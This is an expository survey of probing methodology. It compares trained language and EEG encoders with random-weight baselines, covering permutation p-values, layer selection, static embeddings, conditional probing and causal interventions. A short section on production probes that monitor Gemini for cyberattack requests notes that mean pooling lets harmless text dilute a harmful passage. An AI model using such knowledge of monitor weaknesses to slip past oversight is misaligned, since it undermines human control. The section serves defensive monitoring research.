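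The calculation is pessimistic because the additions are related to the sentence. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, so even a random network gives each token its own recognizable addition. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, but they belong to the same sentence, and mean pooling would combine them anyway. A pooled random transformer is therefore partly a noisy bag of embeddings, which are trained if the model keeps the trained embedding table and random if the whole model is randomized.

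### A hundred random BERTs on film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, proposes a test that compares a trained network with many random ones. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Their software found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran very many tests without correcting for their number.

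The researchers extracted mean-pooled vectors from every layer of BERT-base for 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones and measured its accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation. Then they reinitialized the whole model 100 times and repeated the procedure with each random copy.

Let B be the number of random models. The test computes

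p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If the trained model were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking with the B random models, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can produce. With 20 random models the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. Twenty models are just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the trained model outscores all of them. If one random model matches or beats it, p rises to 0.095.

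Every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random models. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random models matched or beat each pretrained layer, since four would give p = 0.0495. The later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random models.

### How much the film-review test could detect

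The experiment was small, with 900 training sentences per fold for a probe with 768 dimensions. That is well below the threshold of 1,536 sentences that Cover's formula gives for that many dimensions, so the probe could fit almost any labelling of its training data. A test accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 sentences also has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, though part of this error cancels in the comparison.

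Suppose the random models' scores had a standard deviation of two points. To pass, a pretrained layer would have to beat the fifth-highest of the 100 random scores, which would be about 1.7 standard deviations, or 3.4 points, above their mean. A layer with a true advantage of 2.5 points, the advantage InferSent had over RandLSTM on film reviews, would fail more often than not. Using more sentences would help by making the scores more precise. Adding random models would not help much, because it only makes the p-value finer.

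Small samples may not fully explain the IMDb result, however. The random copies had random embedding tables as well as random blocks, and an advantage like GloVe's lead of almost 15 points over random embeddings of the same length should have been visible even with 1,000 sentences. The result is therefore surprising, and the experiment is worth rerunning on a full-sized dataset before anyone relies on it as evidence about BERT.

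Testing each of the twelve layers separately at a threshold of 0.05 gives a good chance of at least one false positive. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042. With 100 random models the p-value can't go that low, so no layer could pass, however well it performed. The corrected test needs at least 239 random models.

A solution that takes less compute is to test one number for the whole network, such as the accuracy of its best layer. The researcher also scores each random model by its own best layer, so the search over layers favours neither the pretrained model nor the random ones, and 20 random models are again enough. To test the upward trend directly, the researcher could apply the same formula to the last layer's accuracy minus the first layer's, calculated for the pretrained model and for each random one.

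### Parts of speech and place names

The same test gave clearer results on two other tasks. For parts of speech, the researchers trained probes on single-token vectors from BERT-base, using 500 sentences and again 100 random copies of the model. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random models. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the tokens and remains after they pass through random layers, so the trained model's score mostly reflects the input.

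The third task used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and a list of places from around the world. The researchers averaged the token vectors in each place name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the average. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains. This time they randomized only the blocks and kept the trained embeddings.

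| | Film reviews | Parts of speech | Place names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-base | Pythia-160m |
| Vector | mean over the sentence | one token | mean over the name |
| What is random | whole model | whole model | blocks only |
| Random copies | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pretrained layers above the random ones | none | middle layers | final layers |

Averaging the trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The embeddings of tokens such as "Paris" or "Siberia" evidently contain rough geography, which the model must have learned from the words that appear near them in its training text. Passing the embeddings through all the random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38. The pretrained blocks did better than the random ones, and by the final layers the pretrained score was about 25 standard deviations above the random average.

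The figure is so large partly because the 100 random models scored almost alike, so it does not mean that the blocks learned a great deal of geography. The gap also includes the 0.07 that random blocks lose from the embeddings, so part of the trained blocks' lead comes from avoiding that loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the pretrained layers' improvement as slight. The result still shows that the trained blocks did something useful that random ones did not, which the film-review experiment failed to show. The trained blocks plausibly helped by combining tokens. "New" and "York" carry little information about longitude separately, but a trained block can turn them into a representation of the city.

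The two experiments differ in model, task, sample and type of randomization, so we can't tell which difference caused the different outcomes. The trained model did, however, pass against the stricter baseline, which had the good embeddings.

### A language model with far more data

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found a large gap between a trained and a fully random language model. It trained a 35-million-parameter model on short synthetic stories, pooled the model's activations over each story, and fitted linear probes to predict the stories' labels. The test used about 250,000 stories, 250 times as many texts as the BERT experiment.

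Probes on a fully reinitialized copy reached only about 40% of the trained model's accuracy, but they still beat chance, as one would expect from a bag of random embeddings. When attention was disabled so that tokens could not exchange information, the trained model retained 50% to 80% of its accuracy, depending on the label. The embeddings and feed-forward networks together therefore supplied more than half of the score for most labels.

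The second control removes attention, so the model encodes each word separately with its trained weights. Randomizing attention doesn't achieve this, because the model still mixes words, though badly. Subtracting the control's score from the full model's shows how much the probe gains from context. This difference may overstate the gain, because the feed-forward networks were trained on the output of attention and may do worse without it than networks trained without attention from the start.

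The experiment shows that random language models don't always match trained ones under a pooled linear probe. We can't determine from it how much of the gap comes from the trained embedding table and how much from the trained blocks, because full randomization removes both.

### A check on brain recordings

Text is a special case because a pooled vector that preserves the words is already useful for many tasks. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, has no words, so if random encoders also do well on EEG, pretrained word vectors can't be the reason.

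In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five published EEG models and one of their own. They compared each with a version that had the same architecture but random weights. At every stage of the network, they averaged the token vectors, standardized the results and fitted logistic regression, much as one would for sentences. They used validation data to choose which stage to report, separately for the pretrained and random versions.

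The next table gives results for sleep staging, which sorts five-second recordings into five sleep stages. The scores are balanced accuracies, the mean of the accuracies for each stage, so guessing gives 0.2. The last three columns give only the gap for other tasks: detecting the brain's response to a rare event (P300), recognizing emotions, and identifying which movement a person is imagining.

| Model | Sleep, pretrained | Sleep, random | Sleep gap | P300 gap | Emotion gap | Movement gap |
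|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | +0.135 | +0.065 | +0.027 | +0.057 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | +0.048 | +0.058 | +0.032 | +0.052 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | −0.033 | −0.052 | −0.003 | −0.100 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | −0.024 | +0.046 | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | −0.035 | +0.047 | −0.005 | – |
| The researchers' own | 0.366 | 0.360 | +0.006 | +0.032 | +0.005 | +0.005 |

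Random initialization matched or beat pretraining for three of the six models on sleep, and for the same three on emotion. The untrained LuMamba had the highest sleep score in the table. But pretraining helped five of the six models on the P300 task.

Simple features explain part of this. Sleep stages differ in how much power the signal has at different frequencies, and a probe on the power in five frequency bands scored 0.51 to 0.52. A random filter also responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others, so pooling the outputs of many such filters probably gives the probe similar information. The band-power baseline is the counterpart of the bag of embeddings for text, and it is hard to beat. On imagined movement it scored about 0.515, while the best pretrained model reached 0.370, so a model can beat its random twin and still do worse than a method with no network.

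Jeon and colleagues cut the training labels to 10% on three further benchmarks and did not find that pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. The gap grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 comparisons, and in three of those five it was still negative.

### How much one random draw can mislead

In the EEG study, Jeon and colleagues also measured how much results depend on the particular random weights, using two independent draws of the random encoder for 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The two scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. The largest difference came from LaBraM on an Alzheimer's disease benchmark, where the draws scored 0.857 and 0.741. That benchmark has only 159 test recordings, from four people.

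If scores are normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 between two draws corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.027, or 2.7 points. RandLSTM's scores on SentEval varied by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, so a single random draw may be tolerable for RandLSTM but not for this comparison. Averaging five draws reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points, and averaging eight reduces it to below one point.

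The three negative gaps on sleep are between 2.4 and 3.5 points, about the size of the typical difference between two draws. Averaging each gap over three seeds reduces the noise, but the gaps are still better evidence that pretraining did not help than that it did harm. CBraMod's gain of 13.5 points and EEGPT's loss of ten points on imagined movement are both far outside this range, and the random version's standard deviation on imagined movement was only 0.3 points.

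### Choosing a layer

An LSTM encoder has one obvious output, but a transformer offers a vector at every layer, and searching over layers can distort the comparison. When Jeon and colleagues picked the best stage by its test score instead of its validation score, the reported peak rose by 0.034 (3.4 points) on average. In nine of 36 cases, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the output when chosen by test score but clearly lost to it when chosen by validation score. The average increase is as large as many of the gaps being measured, so searching only the trained model's layers would be enough to make training appear to help.

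Using the final layer also affects the comparison, because the best vectors often come from elsewhere in the model. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They probed the outputs of eight operations inside each block, such as attention, normalization and the feed-forward activation function. For language models, one fixed location, the second normalization layer at 60% of the depth, recovered on average 86% of what an exhaustive search gained over the final layer.

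A fixed location like this suits a comparison with random encoders because it removes the search for the best layer. It may put the random model at a disadvantage, though, since that model's first layers have lost the least information. Reporting results for both the fixed location and each model's best layer on validation data would address this.

The vector's dimension can also depend on the probing location, and is usually larger inside the feed-forward network than at the block's output. Probing the trained and random models at the same location keeps the dimensions equal.

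Odonnat and colleagues also exclude padding and special tokens before averaging. BERT, for instance, puts a marker at the start of every text. Including it in the average would give the probe the same cue to length as a full stop does.

### Static embeddings and current text benchmarks

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has largely replaced SentEval. Its English version has 56 datasets covering seven types of task. These include classification, which fits a probe to the vectors, and search, clustering and similarity, which mostly use the vectors directly. The current models most similar to the bag of embeddings are static encoders, which also average fixed word vectors. Developers still build them because they are fast. For example, *StaRSE* (2026) presents a compact static encoder for Russian.

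Most recent static encoders take their word vectors from a transformer. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) started from GTE-base, a BERT-sized model trained to produce sentence vectors. For each of 150,000 words, they ran 100 sentences containing that word through the model and averaged the word's output vectors. They then reduced the number of dimensions and removed the few directions in which sentences varied most, which turned out to carry little information about meaning. Finally, they adjusted the word vectors so that averaging them gave sentence similarities like those from GTE-base. The table compares the resulting encoder with other systems on MTEB.

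| System | Type | Length | Sentence tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | static | 300 | 53.7 | 43.1 |
| WordLlama | static | 512 | 60.4 | 50.2 |
| Model2Vec | static | 512 | 62.4 | 51.3 |
| Wada and colleagues | static | 512 | 64.1 | 52.4 |
| SimCSE | transformer | 768 | 62.8 | 48.9 |
| MiniLM-L6 | transformer | 384 | 66.0 | 56.3 |
| GTE-base | transformer | 768 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| LLM2Vec | transformer | 4,096 | 72.9 | 65.0 |

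On sentence tasks, averaging the new word vectors, which were derived from GTE-base, scored more than ten points higher than averaging fastText vectors. Running GTE-base itself added about seven points more, a smaller gain than the one from changing the word vectors. The reason to use the new vectors despite their lower score is speed. On one similarity dataset, encoding with them took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 52.7 seconds for GTE-base.

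These static vectors make the sources of accuracy harder to separate. Using them doesn't require running an encoder, but they were distilled from a trained one. A random encoder built on them would benefit from that training, just as the random TreeLSTM benefited from its parser's. In a comparison with BERT or GTE-base, "pretrained word embeddings" could mean fastText, the model's own input table or distilled vectors like these, and the accuracy gap would be different for each.

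Judging by the earlier results for cosines, the averages probably also understate how well static vectors do with a fitted probe. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ranked 36 models on a selection of MTEB tasks. The embedding model SFR-2 had the highest classification score, 90.8, while the general-purpose language model Gemini Pro scored 85.2, behind ten embedding models. These scores can't be meaningfully subtracted from those in the table above because the selection of tasks differs.

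### The "random encoder" on the leaderboard

MTEB includes a "random encoder" in a different sense from the one used here. The documentation of its Portuguese counterpart, *MTEB(por) — Random Baseline Encoder*, describes a program that computes a hash, a number that depends on the exact text, and uses it as the seed for 768 random numbers. The same text always gets the same vector, but changing one letter produces an unrelated one.

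The leaderboard's random baseline gives unrelated vectors even to reviews that share most of their words, so the probe can't carry anything over from training texts to new ones. It scores at chance, with 50.2% on hate speech detection, 49.5% on toxic language detection and 32.2% on a fact-checking task. These scores are useful for spotting a broken dataset or a model that has learned nothing. An untrained BERT would normally score higher, because it gives similar vectors to texts with the same words. Subtracting the leaderboard's random score from a trained model's score therefore gives the model's margin over chance, not its margin over an untrained encoder.

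To measure the gap on MTEB, a developer can load a model's configuration without its weights, run the classification tasks and repeat this with several seeds. In a second set of runs, the developer would copy in the trained embedding table. Each run takes as much compute as evaluating the trained model once.

### Probes that monitor deployed models

Pooled probes have also moved from research into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal vectors of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The mean-pooled linear probe is one of the paper's baselines, and its best designs are more elaborate. The findings informed the monitoring probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Averaging is a weakness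 when a harmful passage is a small part of a long text, because the harmless tokens dilute its score. One of the new designs takes the highest token score instead.

A random control would be informative for such a monitor, even though its users care about errors rather than the source of its accuracy. Legitimate requests from security staff use much the same vocabulary as attacks. A probe on a model with trained embeddings and random blocks would have access to little more than a request's vocabulary. If it did nearly as well as the real monitor, the test data would probably contain too few harmless requests that look like attacks.

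## What a small or large gap shows about learning

On practical tasks such as sentiment, training the encoder usually adds only a few points. Researchers agree fairly well on the size of this gap but explain it differently, and each explanation leads to a different claim about what the encoder learned.

### Four explanations for a small gap

Conneau and colleagues credit the architecture, citing the untrained LSTM's good scores and the learning curves. The score on SOMO, the replaced-word task, hardly changed during training on translation or next-sentence prediction, so they inferred that the architecture already supplied whatever the network could capture about the task. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) makes a related argument about deep networks in general, attributing the success of linear probes to architectural constraints.

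Wieting and Kiela attribute the small gap between random and trained encoders to the pretrained word embeddings, which even a random encoder can use. They accept that trained encoders are better at some of the subtler probing tasks, but think this advantage hardly helps on the practical tasks.

They also quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who popularized random features in machine learning. When the method works, Rahimi and Recht draw one of two conclusions, both of which fit the same score. In a good mood they conclude that random features are "so powerful", and in a more somber mood that "that problem was trivial".

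A fourth explanation is that the probe learns much of the task itself. Logistic regression can do this when it has thousands of input features and enough labelled sentences. For example, it scored 72.1% on film reviews using a bag of long random embeddings.

Separating these explanations takes extra baselines:

| Competing explanations | Baseline to add | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture or word embeddings | BOREP with the same embeddings and vector length | Credit the architecture only with what the random encoder scores above BOREP |
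| Word embeddings or probe | The same encoder with random word embeddings | Credit the pretrained embeddings with the drop in score |
| Architecture or probe | Mean embedding with a hidden layer in the probe | If it matches the random encoder, the encoder may only have supplied the nonlinearity that a linear probe lacks |
| Powerful features or easy task | Word counts, and an upper limit such as human accuracy | Call the task easy if word counts come close to the limit |

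BOREP and RandLSTM have the same average on the downstream tasks, which is evidence against architecture as the explanation there. But RandLSTM is clearly ahead on probing tasks that depend on word order, so the explanation has to be chosen separately for each task.

### Three cases from the probing tasks

In predicting the tense of the main verb, BOREP scored 86.3%, the ESN and RandLSTM 86.6%, and InferSent 86.8%. With 10,000 test sentences, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the gap between the recurrent random encoders and InferSent is too small to distinguish them. BOREP's score shows that a classifier can do almost as well using the words alone.

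None of these scores shows that a vector identifies the main verb, because a probe that always predicted the most common tense in the sentence would be right 95.2% of the time and beat every encoder in the comparison. To find out whether InferSent tracks the main verb, a researcher would have to separately score the other 4.8%, about 480 sentences, where the most common tense is the wrong answer.

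Errors in the labels also leave little room for scores to improve. An automatic parser produced the labels, and when one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand, only 85.0% of the tense labels were correct. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the true share could be nearer 90%. An encoder can score above the true share only by reproducing some of the parser's errors.

At most, these scores show that entailment training did not make the main verb's tense measurably easier to predict with GloVe embeddings and logistic regression. Other training might make it easier, since SkipThought scored 90.2%, but SkipThought was not tested under matched conditions.

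The pattern is different on CoordInv, the task of detecting swapped clauses. BOREP scored 54.1%, the ESN 60.3%, RandLSTM 63.1% and InferSent 65.8%. BOREP accounts for 4.1 of InferSent's 15.8 points above chance, the untrained recurrence of RandLSTM for another 9.0 and entailment training for the last 2.7. Human judges reached 85.0%, so the task is not trivial, and every encoder's margin above chance was less than half of theirs.

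These scores support the claim that random recurrence lets a linear probe detect some swapped clauses, and that entailment training makes them somewhat easier to detect. The second claim is less secure because it rests on one trained network. These scores don't show that InferSent follows the logic of the sentence. In the swapped version of the earlier example, "I can still feel each one" comes before "they might be only memories", so "each one" appears before the noun it refers to. A probe could detect this from a vector that only roughly records which words came early.

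On SOMO, the four random or encoder-free baselines scored between 49.5% and 50.5%, InferSent 53.0% and SkipThought 54.5%. The gap between InferSent and RandLSTM is 3.3 points, which is larger than in the other two cases and well outside the sampling error. But a probe that is right 53% of the time is still close to guessing, while people reach 81.2%. The scores support only the claim that logistic regression can extract very little information about replaced words from any of these vectors. Even this claim may not hold outside the 2019 set-up, because an untrained LSTM scored 73.3% in 2018 and nobody has explained why.

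A score near chance doesn't prove that the information is missing. On SOMO, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 38.0%, far below chance. Reversing its answers would give 62.0%, so the words do contain information about the label, but the pattern the classifier learned in training is reversed on the test set. This is probably because Conneau and colleagues never used the same replacement word in both sets. A word that marked altered sentences in training can appear in the test set only as an ordinary word. Some of the scores near 50% could therefore combine a useful cue with a misleading one.

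### The objection that encoders cannot add information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* raises a more basic objection. It measures what a representation R reveals about a label T by their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. An encoder computes R from the sentence S and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about T but never add any. If every sentence also gets its own vector, one could in principle work back from the vector to the sentence, so nothing is lost either. Then I(T; R) = I(T; S), whatever the encoder's weights are.

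The paper makes this argument for BERT, but it applies as well to InferSent and almost certainly to RandLSTM. Both encoders will practically never give two different sentences identical vectors, so by this measure the gap between the two encoders is always zero. BOREP is an exception because it discards word order.

The mathematics is correct, but mutual information assumes a perfect probe. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* with the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, although nobody without the key can read the topic from it. The vectors from the "random encoder" on the MTEB leaderboard are much like the encrypted document. They preserve all the information, but a linear probe on them scores at chance.

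A short calculation shows what the gap measures instead. A probe's average loss in bits is H(T | R) plus a shortfall, the extra loss from predicting less well than a perfect probe would. If the trained and random encoders both preserve the sentence, H(T | R) is the same for both and cancels when one subtracts their losses. The difference that remains is

shortfall with the random encoder − shortfall with the trained encoder

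*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives an expression of the same form for the error in estimating how much information a representation adds over a control. Someone estimating mutual information would want to minimize this error, but it is the quantity of interest if we want to know whether training made a property easier to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* compared how much information BERT and fastText embeddings carry about part of speech in eleven languages, using neural networks with tuned depth and size as probes. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less of this information than embeddings that depend on the word alone, such as fastText's. But in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited data. It acknowledges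 that BERT may make grammar easier to extract even if it adds no information, and calls for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), who had both worked on that paper, made one attempt. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, they call the earlier paper's conclusion unintuitive and measure information from the standpoint of an agent with limited data and background knowledge. Processing a sentence can help such an agent.

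The objection does mean that a claim about a gap has to name the probe and the amount of training data, because the gap exists only relative to both. For example, "InferSent knows more about clause order than a random LSTM" is too broad. A correct claim would be that logistic regression trained on 100,000 examples detects swapped clauses more often from InferSent's vectors than from the random LSTM's.

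### Measuring what training adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a representation's can hide what the representation adds. Suppose the word embedding alone predicts the part of speech of 90 words in 100, and a representation encodes only the parts of speech of the other ten. A probe on that representation would be far less accurate than one on the embeddings, so the difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

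Hewitt and colleagues solve this problem by giving the probe the baseline B along with the representation R. They fit two probes and subtract:

performance with [B; R] − performance with [B; 0]

The brackets stand for concatenation, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the inputs the same length. In the example, the first probe could label all 100 words correctly and the second 90, so the representation gets credit for the other ten.

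They applied this to ELMo, using its word embeddings as B and a linear probe. Here are two of their five tasks, in bits:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, ordinary difference | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, conditional | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sentiment, ordinary difference | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Sentiment, conditional | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer looks clearly worse than the first at predicting parts of speech when measured by the ordinary difference, with a drop of 0.04 bits. The drop is only 0.02 bits after conditioning on the word embeddings, because part of the information the second layer lost is already in those embeddings.

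The sentiment probe used the mean of the word vectors, as a sentence classifier would, and conditioning on B barely changed the figure, from 0.18 to 0.17 bits. In theory conditioning can't lower the figure, because the probe could ignore B. The drop must therefore come from fitting, which suggests that differences of 0.01 bits mean little here.

A researcher could apply the method to random encoders by using the random encoder's vector as B and the trained encoder's vector as R. This would be a fairer test for an encoder such as SkipThought, which records word order well but individual words poorly. Even on SICK-E, where SkipThought scored below the best random encoder, it might add information that the random encoder lacks.

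Adding random features often raises the score on its own, so the comparison should be with [B; B′] instead of [B; 0]. B′ comes from a second random encoder with a different seed. With [B; 0], a gain from having 4,096 more features could be attributed to training.

### A readable property may not be used

A good tense score doesn't necessarily mean that an encoder needs tense for the task it was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making tense useless for the task. They selected about 70,000 MultiNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense can't help a network distinguish entailment from contradiction.

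With mean pooling, a probe for tense scored 82.8% on an LSTM encoder trained on the selected pairs and 82.9% on one trained on an equally large sample of the whole corpus. Results for the grammatical number of the subject and object also differed by less than a point between the two encoders.

Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings. Ravichander and colleagues trained the same architecture on the full corpus, and it scored 82.5% starting from GloVe but 61.4% starting from random word vectors, even though training updated the vectors in both cases.

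They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In one version, half the strings contained a c in a random place, which was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well when the encoder was small. An untrained LSTM would probably have preserved the c too, since random recurrence keeps traces of every word, but they did not test one.

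Ravichander and colleagues object that random encoders and bag-of-words baselines do not isolate what the training task contributes. They are right that a random encoder can't show whether the task required a property. Showing that takes a comparison between two trained encoders, like theirs. But if the word embeddings are frozen, as in InferSent, a matched random encoder isolates what the learned weights add to the probe's accuracy.

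To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change its internal vectors and observe its output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test in which Elazar and colleagues used a linear probe to find the directions that encode a property, removed these directions from the vectors and measured how much the model's performance changed.

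Recent work has found cases where probe accuracy and the effects of changing the vectors disagree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a direction that separates spatial questions from logical ones. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could use this direction throughout the early layers, 0 to 15, but changing the vectors along it had the largest effect at layer 5, which the probe's accuracy did not single out. In BAGEL, a probe could read the direction in certain layers, but changing it had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of evidence for probes that predict a model's answers when it is told to answer incorrectly.

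There is also a case for taking readable directions seriously. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* notes that interventions of this kind have empirically supported the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models store concepts along straight directions. Layer 5 of Chameleon-7B fits that view, since the direction there was both readable and influential. A probe can therefore suggest where to intervene, but an intervention is needed to show whether the direction influences the model.

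None of this is a problem for someone who only wants sentence vectors as features. If a new classifier can predict tense from InferSent's vectors, it doesn't matter whether judging entailment required tense.

### Why a zero gap can hide learning

The average gap can be small because gains and losses cancel out. In the 2018 study, training an LSTM on translation into French made top-level phrases much easier to recover from its sentence vectors and individual words much harder, but the average downstream score barely changed.

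The probe may also be unable to extract what the network learned. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its internal vectors on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85%, while an attention probe, which learns how to combine vectors from the whole sequence, reached 87.98%. The attention probe scored only 28.24% when the researchers trained it on random labels, so it had not just learned to answer the questions itself. With only the linear probe, they might have concluded that the vectors contained almost no information about the answer.

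*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes. A zero gap between trained and random encoders with logistic regression is therefore evidence only about properties that a linear probe can read. Training may have added information that needs a different probe to detect, or that none of the tasks tests.

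### Why a positive gap does not identify what was learned

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example of how a probe can learn a task itself. It tracked what linear probes could read from language models during pretraining, starting before the first training step. On three sets of number tasks, the probe already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the untrained model. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probe's training data, so a linear probe could learn a value for each number and subtract one from the other. The paper therefore does not claim that the model encodes the comparison.

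Even if pretraining had raised the score to 0.95, the positive gap would not have shown whether the network compares the numbers. Pretraining might only have made each number easier to recognize, which would help the probe do the subtraction.

Baselines that use only the words can show how much of a probe's accuracy is left to explain. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's eleventh layer identified emotions with 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A probe on the model's token embeddings scored 54.5%, and a classifier using weighted word frequencies scored 54.6%. The embeddings account for 83% of the margin over chance. None of the paper's four baselines is the same model with random blocks, so the remaining nine points could come entirely from what the blocks learned or partly from the architecture.

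*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why shuffled labels are not enough as the only control. Its probes consistently beat shuffled labels in all five models, but they did not beat a word-based baseline in every model and layer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is stricter for one of its moral-judgement tasks, requiring a mean-pooled probe to beat a word-frequency baseline by at least ten percentage points. The threshold is arbitrary, but it guards against treating a small advantage over that baseline as evidence of deeper understanding.

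Even a large gap may reflect a different property that correlates with the labeled one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes predicting the model's vectors from known properties, rather than the properties from the vectors. A researcher could then include word content, sentence length and tense as predictors and measure how much of the vectors' variation tense explains beyond the other two. This helps separate overlapping properties, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them, because a property may explain little of the variation and still strongly affect the output.

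*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the step from "a probe can read this" to "the network computes this" as a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. Collecting more data does not fix it. Comparing the trained network with random ones removes many such errors, but the paper calls this a low bar because several incompatible explanations of the trained network may all pass this test.

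### From scores to claims

The table assumes matched encoders, several seeds and correct padding. "Equal" means equal within the error of the comparison.

| Pattern of scores | Claim it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A long bag of random word embeddings comes close to the trained encoder (SICK-E) | Recognizing the words is nearly enough for this task | A task on which word-only baselines do badly |
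| BOREP, random LSTM and trained encoder are equal and well above chance (Tense) | The embeddings and the probe account for the score, and this training added nothing measurable | Accuracy on the sentences where the words mislead |
| BOREP is lower, and random LSTM and trained encoder are equal | The untrained architecture makes the property easier to read, and this training added nothing measurable | A stronger probe, and other random architectures |
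| Scores rise from BOREP to random LSTM to trained encoder (CoordInv) | Random recurrence and learned weights both make the label easier to predict | Simpler cues that could explain the rise |
| BOREP and random LSTM are about equal, and the trained encoder is higher (product reviews) | The learned weights make the label easier to predict | Which property accounts for the gain |
| The trained encoder is below the random one (word content after autoencoder training) | Training made the property harder for this probe to read | Conditional probing and a stronger probe |
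| All scores are near chance, but people succeed (SOMO) | This probe reads little or nothing about the property from these vectors | A stronger probe, and whether the data split misleads it |
| The ordinary gap is zero or negative, but the conditional score is positive | The trained vector adds something that the random one lacks | The same test with a second random encoder in place of the trained one |
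| The trained encoder is higher, and removing the readable direction changes the model's output | The model uses something along that direction | Whether another property shares the direction |
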